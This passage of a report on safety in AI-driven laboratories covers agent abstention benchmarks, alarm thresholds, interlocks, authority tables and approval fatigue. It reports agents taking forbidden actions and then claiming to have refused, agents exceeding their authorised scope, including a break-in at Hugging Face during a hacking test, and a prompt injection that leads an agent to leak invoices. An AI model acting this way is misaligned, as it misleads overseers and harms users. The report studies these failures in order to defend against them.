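The fall is so steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps, and about half of its questions were relevant. When it had only the written task and no access to the database, it resolved 11%, because most gaps become visible only during the work. A laboratory therefore can't expect an agent to raise all its questions before the runs begin.

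A system can ask too often as well as too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should carry out one and refuse or query the other. An agent that always acts, or never does, scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models carried out 81% of the tasks they should have, but held back on only 59% of those they should have refused or queried.

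Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. That is worrying for laboratories, where two thermometers may disagree. In the categories where the problem appeared during the work, the agent had seen the problem and gone ahead anyway in 74% of the failures. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The models were no more careful with actions that changed something than with requests for information. An ordinary program that compares the two thermometers is much more dependable than an agent that sees both readings but may ignore the difference.

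Some of these scores are probably out of date, because developers have since released stronger models. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that skill at carrying out tasks had little to do with skill at holding back, and in some families of models the newer versions were better at carrying out tasks but worse at holding back. AbstentionBench, an earlier benchmark from 2025, also found that larger models and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem of unanswerable questions. Training may help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions, it improved both on the kind of task it had practised and on the kind it had not.

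### The agent's own confidence

An agent can state how confident it is in each decision and ask a person whenever that confidence falls below a threshold, such as 90%. The laboratory can check the stated confidence against results. If an agent claims 95% confidence in 400 decisions and is right in 340 of them, its actual accuracy is 85%, and the laboratory can adjust for the difference. The adjustment may stop working when the developer updates the model or the chemistry changes.

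A correction also can't help when the agent's confidence and its mistake have the same cause. If a thermometer has slipped out of the liquid, every later reading fits the agent's false belief, so the agent becomes more confident as the danger grows. Trinh and colleagues found one group of failures in which agents confidently held wrong beliefs and never detected that anything was missing. They partly blame benchmarks, most of which give a lucky guess the same score as one the agent checked.

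A laboratory should also take its record of what happened from the equipment, because agents do not reliably report whether they stopped. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have refused to act, the agents in *AgentAbstain* took the forbidden action and then claimed to have refused. In another 18%, they did nothing but did not say there was a problem. In a laboratory, a chemist could then arrive in the morning to find an idle reactor and no message.

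Low confidence is still a good reason for the agent to send the chemist a request, but high confidence shouldn't cancel a request that another signal has triggered.

### False alarms and the choice of threshold

Hazardous steps are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 steps are hazardous, and that a detector recognises 90% of hazardous steps (its sensitivity) but also raises an alarm on 4% of harmless ones. It raises

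5 × 0.9 + 995 × 0.04 = 4.5 + 39.8 = 44.3 alarms

Only 4.5 of these alarms, about 10%, are real. Whether that is too few depends on the costs. Suppose that each alarm costs $125 of the chemist's and the reactor's time, that she stops every hazardous step she is asked about, and that a hazardous step she isn't asked about causes $10,000 of harm on average. By the cost rule, the system should ask whenever the chance of a hazard is above 125/10,000, or 1 in 80. An alarm with a 1 in 10 chance of being real is well above that threshold, so it is worth answering.

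The laboratory can make the detector more or less sensitive by moving its threshold. The table compares three settings over 1,000 steps, using invented error rates.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Hazards missed | Total cost | Total cost if a missed hazard costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 15% | 154 | 0.1 | $20,269 | $29,269 |
| Middle | 90% | 4% | 44 | 0.5 | $10,538 | $55,538 |
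| High | 70% | 1% | 13 | 1.5 | $16,681 | $151,681 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches one more hazard, saving $10,000, but adds $3,856 in alarm costs. Lowering it again to low catches only 0.4 more, saving $4,000, but adds another $13,731. The middle setting is therefore cheapest unless a missed hazard costs enough to justify the low setting's extra alarms, as in the last column.

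The calculation assumes that the chemist takes every alarm seriously, which is doubtful when nine out of ten are false. One remedy is to require a second detector to agree before the system asks. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, the two catch 81% of hazards and raise false alarms on only 0.16% of harmless steps. The chemist would get about 6 alarms instead of 44, of which 72% would be real, and the total cost would be slightly lower, at about $10,200. Detectors that share a thermometer don't have independent errors, so these figures wouldn't apply to them. Requiring both detectors to agree also always misses more hazards than either would alone. For hazards that could injure someone, it's safer to let either detector raise the alarm.

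The best threshold also changes when the equipment improves. If better pumps reduce the hazardous steps from five in 1,000 to one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms at the middle threshold are real, and the high threshold becomes cheaper than the middle one ($4,336 versus $6,108).

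## Building the limits and approvals into the equipment

A signal that makes the system stop and ask is useful only if the agent can't ignore it, and the same is true of every limit and approval in the authority table. The laboratory has to enforce them outside the agent, because an agent can misread written instructions or lose track of them during a long task. Software agents have also exceeded their authorised scope. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the company Hugging Face, as the evaluation group METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

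A limit is outside the agent's control only if the agent can't change the limit, the program that checks it, or the measurement that the program uses. Suppose a separate program refuses any feed rate above a maximum in the invented reactor, but reads the maximum from a settings file that the agent can edit. The agent could then raise the maximum itself. If the agent can recalibrate the thermometer, it could also shift the temperature at which a limit takes effect by ten degrees without changing the limit's setting, perhaps by mistake.

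### From the authority table to the pump

Each kind of entry in the authority table needs a different mechanism. If the agent may decide alone, a program accepts any request within a stated range. If it must ask first, the program holds the request until an approval arrives from an account the agent can't use. If it may never take an action, the simplest solution is to give it no command for that action.

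The entries also have to be exact. A program can enforce "no more than 4 degrees above the reviewed run, with these two materials, for 12 runs", but not "don't go much hotter". The invented laboratory might enforce its entries in six layers.

| Layer | In the invented reactor | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved methods | The agent has commands for feeding, heating, sampling and rinsing, but none for opening the drain | A dangerous combination of permitted steps |
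| Validation of each request | A program refuses feed rates and temperatures outside the approved range | A permitted value that is wrong for what is in the vessel |
| Approval of the campaign | The chemist approves the materials, the range and the number of runs | A hazard that she didn't think of |
| Device limits | The feed pump can't run faster than three times the planned rate | A slow feed into a vessel that nothing is stirring |
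| Interlocks | A flow switch closes the feed valve when the coolant stops | A fault that the switch doesn't measure |
| Emergency stop | A button closes the feed and leaves the coolant running | A fault that nobody notices in time |

Approved methods, validation and campaign approval apply to the agent's requests, so they can't help when a hose comes loose. Device limits, interlocks and the emergency stop act on the equipment regardless of what the agent requested. The laboratory shouldn't count these as six independent safeguards, because several of them may run on the same server or use the same thermometer.

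### What the checks did in the Toronto study

Liu and colleagues tried several of these layers at the University of Toronto in a November 2026 study of 24 small reactions and four control samples. Their agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and ordered measurements from a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument. The instrument separates a sample's ingredients and helps identify them by molecular mass.

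Before the campaign, the interface showed the researcher a card with the objective, the samples the agent could use, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections (one injection is one measurement of one sample). Approving this card was the only sign-off for the campaign. A separate switch allowed the agent to submit work, and the researcher could turn it off at any time.

Software then checked each request in three places. The agent's server compared it with the approved limits and checked the switch and the emergency stop. The laboratory's database confirmed that the sample existed and opened a record for the measurement. Finally, a program on the instrument's computer checked that nobody else was using the instrument, that the queue had room and that the method was on an approved list.

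The agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher hadn't yet switched on agent execution | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two submissions competing for it |
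| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 | Counting one sample twice against the limit |
| The queue of 20 was full | 1 | Overloading the instrument |

Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent adjusted. When the switch was off, for example, it posted its request for the researcher to review. Only 12 of the 465 calls led to a refusal, but many of the calls probably only read or analysed data. Refusals were more common when the agent tried to submit samples, with ten refusals and only 31 injections submitted successfully.

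None of the 12 requests was dangerous. The checks on the method and the number of injections never had to refuse anything, so the campaign didn't test the limits that would matter most in a hazardous experiment.

The agent's longest period without a message from a researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, in which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. This is good evidence that one approval can cover a night's work. But all 12 refusals came in the campaign's first 52 minutes, so the checks had nothing to stop for most of the unattended period. It is unknown how well they would work against an agent that kept trying to get round them.

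The researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 without going through the approval step, and a faulty program might be able to do the same. A laboratory instrument could prevent this by rejecting unsigned settings, as the equipment at the Large Hadron Collider does. The interface also needs a quick way to amend and reapprove a campaign, because otherwise people will bypass approval whenever their plans change.

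The Toronto emergency stop blocks new submissions and freezes the campaign until a person releases it, but it lets any injection in progress finish. Nobody used it during the campaign. Letting a seven-minute measurement finish is probably harmless, but the same design in the invented reactor could leave the feed pump running for half an hour. The Toronto checks also did not cover chemical hazards, a gap that El Agente Seguro might fill.

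A limit can also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored measurements to the agent with different maximum numbers of injections. When the maximum was small, the agent typically measured the best reaction conditions at about its seventh injection. When it could measure all 28 samples, it went through them in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran only one replay with a maximum of 28, but it suggests that an agent with a generous limit may choose less carefully. The chemist should therefore approve only as many hotter runs as she needs, which may be far fewer than she would tolerate.

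### Keeping a temperature inside its limit

The Toronto checks compare a request with a fixed list, but whether a feed rate is safe depends on what the reactor is doing at that moment. *Safe-SDL* proposes to handle this with a constraint set, a control barrier function and a series of transaction steps.

The framework describes the state of the laboratory as a list of numbers, x, such as temperatures, volumes and positions. The constraint set contains the states in which every constraint holds:

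c_i(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint i

Let T be how many degrees the mixture in the invented reactor is above its working temperature. If the laboratory sets the limit at 10 degrees, the constraint is T − 10 ≤ 0. Other constraints might cap the volume in the vessel or forbid feeding while the stirrer is off.

A constraint shows where the limit is, but a mixture that has reached the limit may already be warming too fast to stop. A control barrier function therefore restricts how quickly the system may approach it. Here the function is the distance left to the limit:

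h = 10 − T

The controller permits an action only if

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the laboratory chooses. A large distance may shrink quickly, a small one must shrink slowly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all.

Suppose the jacket cools the mixture by 1 degree a minute and the feed heats it by u degrees a minute, where u is 1 at the planned feed rate and 2 at twice that rate. T then changes by u − 1 degrees a minute. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the rule becomes

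u ≤ 1 + 0.1 × (10 − T)

If the agent requests a feed rate that breaks this rule, the controller uses the nearest rate that satisfies it instead. The table gives feed rates as multiples of the planned rate.

| Degrees above working temperature | Fastest permitted feed | If the agent asks for 1.4 | If the agent asks for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
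| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even if the agent requests triple the planned feed throughout the run, the temperature approaches the limit without passing it. The controller enforces this limit regardless of the agent's reasons for requesting more feed.

This guarantee depends on the equation being right. Suppose deposits in the jacket have halved the cooling to 0.5 degrees a minute, and the agent keeps requesting as much feed as the controller allows. The controller still permits the planned feed at the limit, so the mixture keeps warming. It levels off only at 15 degrees, where the permitted feed has fallen to half the planned rate and the weaker cooling can balance the heating.

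A stirrer failure would be worse, because the equation leaves it out. Unreacted feed would collect in the vessel while the mixture cooled, and the controller would permit more than twice the planned feed. Preventing this requires another variable in the model for the unreacted material, and some way for the laboratory to estimate it. *Safe-SDL* also assumes that the controls have enough influence over the dangerous quantity. Once a lot of unreacted feed is in the vessel, closing the pump may not stop the temperature from rising, in which case no available action would satisfy the rule.

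### Treating each command as a transaction

A barrier function assumes continuous measurement and control, but an agent sends separate commands. *Safe-SDL* therefore treats each command as a transaction, an idea from databases, where a transfer between two accounts either completes or doesn't happen at all. It calls the procedure CRUTD, after the initials of its first five steps. Suppose the agent asks to add the rest of the feed twice as fast.

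1. **Create:** The system logs the request and the agent's reasons for it.
2. **Read:** It reserves the pump, so that no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo:** It simulates the whole change, including the temperatures along the way.
4. **Test:** It compares the simulated path with the constraints.
5. **Do:** It sends the command to the pump, and aborts if the readings depart too far from the simulation.
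6. **Confirm:** It checks that the reactor has reached the intended state, then releases the pump.

Unlike a database, which can reverse a half-finished transfer, a reactor can't return an ingredient to its bottle. If the system aborts during the feed, it must go on to a safe state by steps the laboratory has worked out beforehand.

*Safe-SDL* illustrates the procedure with an AI planner that issues a command to inject all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a temperature of 300°C, the system rejects the command, and the planner changes it to an addition over 30 minutes. The paper calls this a documented intervention but provides no measurements from it, and leaves deployment results to later versions. Control theorists have proved that barrier functions work when their assumptions hold, but experiments still need to test whether the whole framework prevents accidents in real laboratories.

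The simulation step has had a small test on real equipment. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that sends commands to a pipetting robot only after they pass a simulation that starts from the robot's current state. The system rejected an attempt to lower eight pipette tips, which spanned at least 72.0 millimetres, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. However, the simulation didn't predict that a film of dye inside the tips would add about 40% more dye to some samples than the agent intended. The agent found the cause by running further experiments.

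Distances and volumes are much easier to simulate than how liquids stick and mix, and an unfamiliar reaction is probably harder still. The robot handled only dye and water, so the trials didn't test the system's rules for preventing dangerous chemical combinations. Until experiments provide a better model of a new reaction, *Safe-SDL* recommends assuming that it may release more heat than expected.

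### Reviewed drivers, approved plans and rule checks

Other designs rely less on predicting what the chemistry will do. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives an agent a catalogue of commands. Each command belongs to a driver, a small program that operates one device. Engineers write and review the drivers, and the agent can only choose a command and fill in the values. The agent can help improve a driver between experiments, but the new version must pass review before any agent can use it.

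PUDA checks that the command exists and that every required value is present, of the right type and within range. This would stop an agent from making up a command to run the hypothetical reactor's pump backwards. It wouldn't stop the agent from feeding an unstirred vessel at a permitted rate, unless an engineer had written a check for stirring into the driver. Ren and colleagues state that PUDA doesn't certify chemical safety or guarantee that every command is safe, and they have yet to add a simulator.

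PUDA can also require a person's approval for riskier actions, but it relies on the approval features of the software the agent runs in. If a user switches those features off, the driver may be unable to detect that an approval is missing. For hazardous actions, it's better for the driver itself to require proof of approval.

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a system from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which an agent writes a complete plan, and a user can approve, edit or reject individual steps before any of them runs. The system saves its state while it waits, so the user can take as long as necessary. Seeing the whole plan helps a reviewer notice two steps that are harmless separately but dangerous together. However, a plan can't include choices that depend on later results.

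Plan review is also optional, and users can turn it on or off with a typed command while the system is running. *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey as requiring approval of plans before any contact with hardware, which is a stricter requirement than Hellert and colleagues describe. They do say that the facility's policy requires a person to approve operations that write to the control system. A laboratory with such a switch should lock it on during a hazardous campaign, so that a user in a hurry can't turn off the review.

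A program can also check how devices affect one another. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, presents a tool with 11 general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. One rule forbids a robot arm from entering a device whose door is closed. RABIT intercepts each command and checks whether the state of the equipment permits it, so it can stop commands that are valid on their own but dangerous in the wrong order, which a range check would miss. After each command runs, RABIT compares the actual state of the equipment with the expected one.

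To test RABIT, a collaborator acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 unsafe changes to experiment scripts for a set of cheap robot arms and mock devices. RABIT initially caught eight. It caught 12 after the team modified it, and 13 (81%) after they added a simulator. It caught all six changes that could have broken expensive equipment and raised no false alarms.

The 81% is probably too high, because the team had improved the tool after seeing which changes it missed. With only 16 cases, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 54% to 96%. Wattoo and colleagues warn against expecting the same rate in practice. In one failure, RABIT let an experiment continue without a vial because the gripper had no sensor to detect whether it was holding one. RABIT also doesn't account for people nearby, and it responds to a violation by stopping, which could leave an arm holding something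 volatile.

Writing the rules takes work and introduces new errors. A researcher in the Hein Lab spent about three hours describing the equipment to RABIT, and correcting the description took around four more. One mistake was a minus sign in place of a plus sign in a position. A second person should therefore check every limit.

These designs can work together. The invented laboratory could cap the feed rate in a reviewed driver and add a rule that the pump won't run unless the stirrer is turning and the coolant is flowing. The chemist could then approve the evening's plan, including a range of conditions for the runs the agent hasn't chosen yet.

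### Interlocks and emergency stops

Drivers, plans and rule checks run on computers that can crash or contain bugs, so an interlock should work without them. In the invented reactor, a flow switch in the coolant line could connect directly to the feed valve. A spring closes the valve whenever it loses power, so a broken wire or a power cut also stops the feed. The valve stays shut until someone resets it at the reactor, because if it reopened as soon as the coolant returned, the agent could keep trying to feed a vessel whose coolant pump was failing. The agent can read that the interlock has tripped but has no command to reset the interlock.

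The interlock must measure the condition that safety depends on. A sensor that detects electricity reaching the stirrer's motor would miss a loose blade, but one that measures the motor's turning force might detect it, because a bare shaft meets less resistance.

Some limits don't need a sensor. *Safe-SDL* recommends restricting the total energy available for release, and fitting pressure vessels with relief valves or bursting discs that open without a computer signal. In the invented reactor, a small measuring chamber could hold the feed for one run and refill only between runs. If the pump ran at full speed, it could still deliver the feed too fast, but it couldn't deliver more than the chamber held.

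Interlocks don't work if people stop using them. Staff at the Berlinguette Lab, also in British Columbia, told Wattoo and colleagues that they had abandoned their safety sensors because they worried about false alarms and malfunctions. A laboratory should replace a sensor that trips without cause rather than bypass it permanently, because a bypass removes the protection. If someone has to bypass an interlock for maintenance, the request checks should block any new campaign until the interlock is back in service.

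An emergency stop is for hazards that nobody foresaw. It works only if someone notices the hazard in time, so it can't replace an interlock. It should usually cut the power to a robot arm, but it should keep the reactor's coolant flowing and, unless the stirrer has failed, keep the stirrer running. A stop button on the chemist's phone is useful but depends on the network, so the reactor shouldn't start a new run after losing contact with the phone. Anyone, including the agent, should be able to use the emergency stop, but only a person who has found the cause should be able to release it.

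### The finished authority table

The table below summarizes the decisions for the invented reactor. A veto here includes stopping something that has already begun. The "request checker" is the program that validates requests, and it accepts only limits that the right people have signed. It also has an outer limit beyond the operating envelope and refuses every request past that limit, even one the chemist has approved. The table assumes that the backup cooling lasts until the mixture has finished reacting. Safety staff must still approve dangerous purchases, larger quantities and releases to the drain or outside air, and the agent has no command for any of these.

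| Decision | Who decides | Who may veto | What acts automatically | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a campaign with a new reaction or purpose | The professor and an outside reviewer | The technician, if it creates a new kind of waste | The request checker refuses runs without a signed approval | The campaign doesn't start |
| Change the envelope, the outer limit or this table | The chemist and a colleague | The professor | The request checker rejects unsigned changes | The old version stays in force |
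| Choose conditions inside the envelope | The agent | The chemist | The request checker refuses values outside the envelope | The agent's choice stands |
| Choose conditions between the envelope and the outer limit | The chemist | The professor | The request checker holds the request | The agent chooses a run inside the envelope |
| Start a run | The agent, once the technician has checked the bottles | The chemist or the technician | An interlock blocks the feed without coolant flow and stirring | The run starts if the bottles have passed the check |
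| Change the feed rate during a run | The agent | The chemist | The controller caps the rate | The change goes ahead up to the cap |
| Respond when the coolant stops | The equipment, then the chemist | Nobody | An interlock closes the feed and the backup pump starts | Cooling continues, no new run starts, and the system calls a colleague |
| Respond when the stirrer stops | The equipment, then the chemist | Nobody | An interlock closes the feed and keeps the stirrer off | Cooling continues, the stirrer stays off, and the system calls a colleague |
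| Restart after a fault | The chemist, after a look inside the vessel | Anyone in the room | The interlock stays shut until a person resets it on site | The reactor stays out of use |
| Send a normal run to the waste bottle | The agent | The technician | A level sensor stops the waste pump when the bottle is full | The material goes to waste |
| Send a failed run to the waste bottle | The chemist | The technician | The request checker keeps the waste valve closed | The material stays in the vessel and the night's runs end |
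| Use an ordinary result | The agent | The chemist, the next day | The system saves the raw data | The agent uses the result |
| Use a surprisingly good result | The chemist, after the agent repeats the measurement | A colleague | The yield model leaves the result out | The result stays out of the model |
| Use the emergency stop | Anyone, including the agent | Nobody | The feed closes and cooling continues | The reactor stays stopped |

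## Keeping human review effective

The authority table gives the chemist some decisions to approve and others to veto, but she isn't an effective safeguard if she approves requests without reading them, or reads them carefully without knowing enough about the run to see what is wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how industrial plants end up with supervisors in this position. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over is harder than the routine work the machine now does, and the operator gets little practice at it.

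### What happens to a person who only supervises

Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, according to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, and a night at the hypothetical reactor lasts twelve hours. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm has to detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

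Operators' skills also decline without practice. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. An expert who has only monitored the plant for years may control it like a beginner, and she will have to take over just when it is behaving strangely. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never learn those skills. The chemist in the example learned by doing reactions herself, but a student who joins the laboratory now might never control one.

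*Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI-run laboratories. It adds that funders could speed up the loss of skill by rewarding fast AI-driven output over slow experimental validation. This is plausible, but the paper is an opinion article and doesn't test the claim.

A supervisor also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A researcher on call at home doesn't get that time. Scientific American reports that when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night at A-Lab, the robots halt and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. Because the robots have already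 stopped, the student has time to work out what happened. However, a camera would show much less about what has reacted inside a closed vessel than about a jammed rack.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose deposits build up in a reactor's cooling jacket, and the controller responds by making the coolant colder. The temperature of the mixture looks normal until the coolant can't get any colder. The chemist's screen should therefore show how hard the cooling system is working as well as the mixture's temperature.

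### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. People can also rely on a machine too little and overrule good advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested older systems than today's AI agents.

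The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
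|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. This supports comparing the chemist and the agent separately for each decision, as the invented laboratory did. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average, which casts doubt on that popular remedy.

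In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input, whereas a chemist who can only approve or refuse a run can do less damage because she can't replace a safe temperature with a dangerous one. She can still miss a hazard, but that run would have gone ahead without her anyway, or she can refuse a good run. The experiments on these systems also varied widely and mostly measured average performance, so they provide little evidence about rare, severe errors.

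### Approval fatigue

The best-known example of approval fatigue comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests were probably safe.

According to the blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, in a test. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat throughout, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. The drop in the human rate may partly reflect who reached 50 requests, since people who approve everything quickly may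 get there more often.

Some users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Some incidents involved both problems.

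A long run of approvals is poor evidence that an agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a chemist has approved 200 requests in a row, the laboratory should find out how carefully she read them before giving the agent more authority.

People can approve actions they shouldn't even when there are too few requests to tire them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of the overreaching ones.

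Participants were most likely to allow an action that looked helpful. 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have wanted the call, so their approvals were not necessarily mistakes. A request for a slightly hotter run is similar because it is plausible and might be useful, but is outside what the chemist approved.

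### The load in a protein laboratory

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a project that shows how much work human reviewers can face. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo Bioworks ran them in its automated laboratory in Boston. Each experiment used a 384-well plastic plate, on which GPT-5 could test 78 mixtures four times each. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698.

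The project tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in six months. (Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* says two months, but in the paper that was the time for only the last three of the six rounds.) Review time depends mainly on what the reviewer approves.

| What a person approves | Number | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
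| Each mixture | 36,000 | 1 minute | 600 hours |
| Each plate | 580 | 1 minute | 10 hours |
| Each plate, more carefully | 580 | 10 minutes | 97 hours |
| Each round | 6 | 2 hours | 12 hours |

Approving every mixture would take 15 of the 26 weeks, at 40 hours a week, and few reviewers would still be paying attention by the second week. One minute is probably too short to review a plate of 78 mixtures, but ten minutes would be enough to look for odd patterns.

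Ginkgo's staff also wrote all the instrument protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the equipment. Six people monitored the laboratory remotely. Between rounds, the team improved two of the main ingredients and bought others that GPT-5 had suggested. A program checked every design before it was run, and GPT-5 was asked for twice as many designs as the team needed because some would fail.

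The team found serious design flaws in two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed, in both cases after running the plate. One had too much liquid in its wells. In the other, GPT-5's code had converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, so every well contained only two of its intended ingredients. A person approving mixtures one at a time might have missed this error after the first few hundred, but a short summary of the whole plate would have made it obvious.

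Scientific American describes a GPT-5 design with so many ingredients that the calculated amount of water was negative. Technicians noticed and ran it anyway with a slightly larger total volume. This may be the overfilled plate, although Smith and colleagues say they discovered that flaw only afterwards. Increasing the volume was sensible for a harmless protein, but in a hazardous reaction it would create a new experiment, which the technician should send back for approval.

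Two flawed plates did the project very little harm, so carefully reviewing all 480 wouldn't have been worth 80 hours. At the same rate, the hypothetical reactor would have about 12 flawed runs a year, some of which could be dangerous.

### Fewer decisions and whole plans

A laboratory can reduce reviewer fatigue by asking for fewer, larger decisions, such as one approval for a whole campaign instead of one for every run. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar option, Plan Mode, which lets users edit and approve the agent's whole plan before it acts. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may be reading plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to improve it. These rejection rates don't show how many dangerous plans people catch.

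Yan's experiment shows that cutting the number of requests isn't enough to keep human review effective. In one group, an AI model handled 8 of the 18 actions by itself and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. Participants allowed 46.1% of those 7, so there was no sign that fewer requests made them more careful.

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. About 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people approved each action separately. Most went ahead because a participant said yes when asked. The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, but it suggests that an "ask" rule mostly postpones the decision. The chemist should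 settle as much as she can in the afternoon, including what the agent must never do, and save "ask" for cases where she will know more later.

Reviewing each night's plan doesn't have to take much less time than approving every run. If she spends 20 minutes on each plan, she will spend 83 hours a year on review, compared with 100 hours for approving every run. But she would see the 12 runs together and could notice that each one was a little hotter than the last.

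### Showing what the action would do

An approval request can make a hazard easier or harder to see. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious text in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, and the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the type of action are allowed, but the report's contents are not.

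They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and assigned 20 people to each of four displays.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
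| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but it is less certain that rearranging the information helped. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display. Real reviewers might do worse, because they would rarely see a series of requests in which half were unsafe.

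In the invented reactor example, the message "Start the feed at the approved rate" looks routine unless it adds that the vessel still holds 20 minutes' worth of unreacted material. That detail should come from pump and stirrer records, because the agent may not know or mention what is in the vessel. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, which the laboratory could copy from its hazard table.

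### Predicting first, and planting errors

To reduce automation bias, the laboratory can make the chemist write down her own prediction before she sees the agent's. For a hotter run, she might predict how many degrees below its danger point the mixture will stay. If she predicts 6 and the agent predicts 12, neither number should be relied on until they have found the reason for the difference. The prediction should require some thought, since people can fill in routine forms and logs without thinking.

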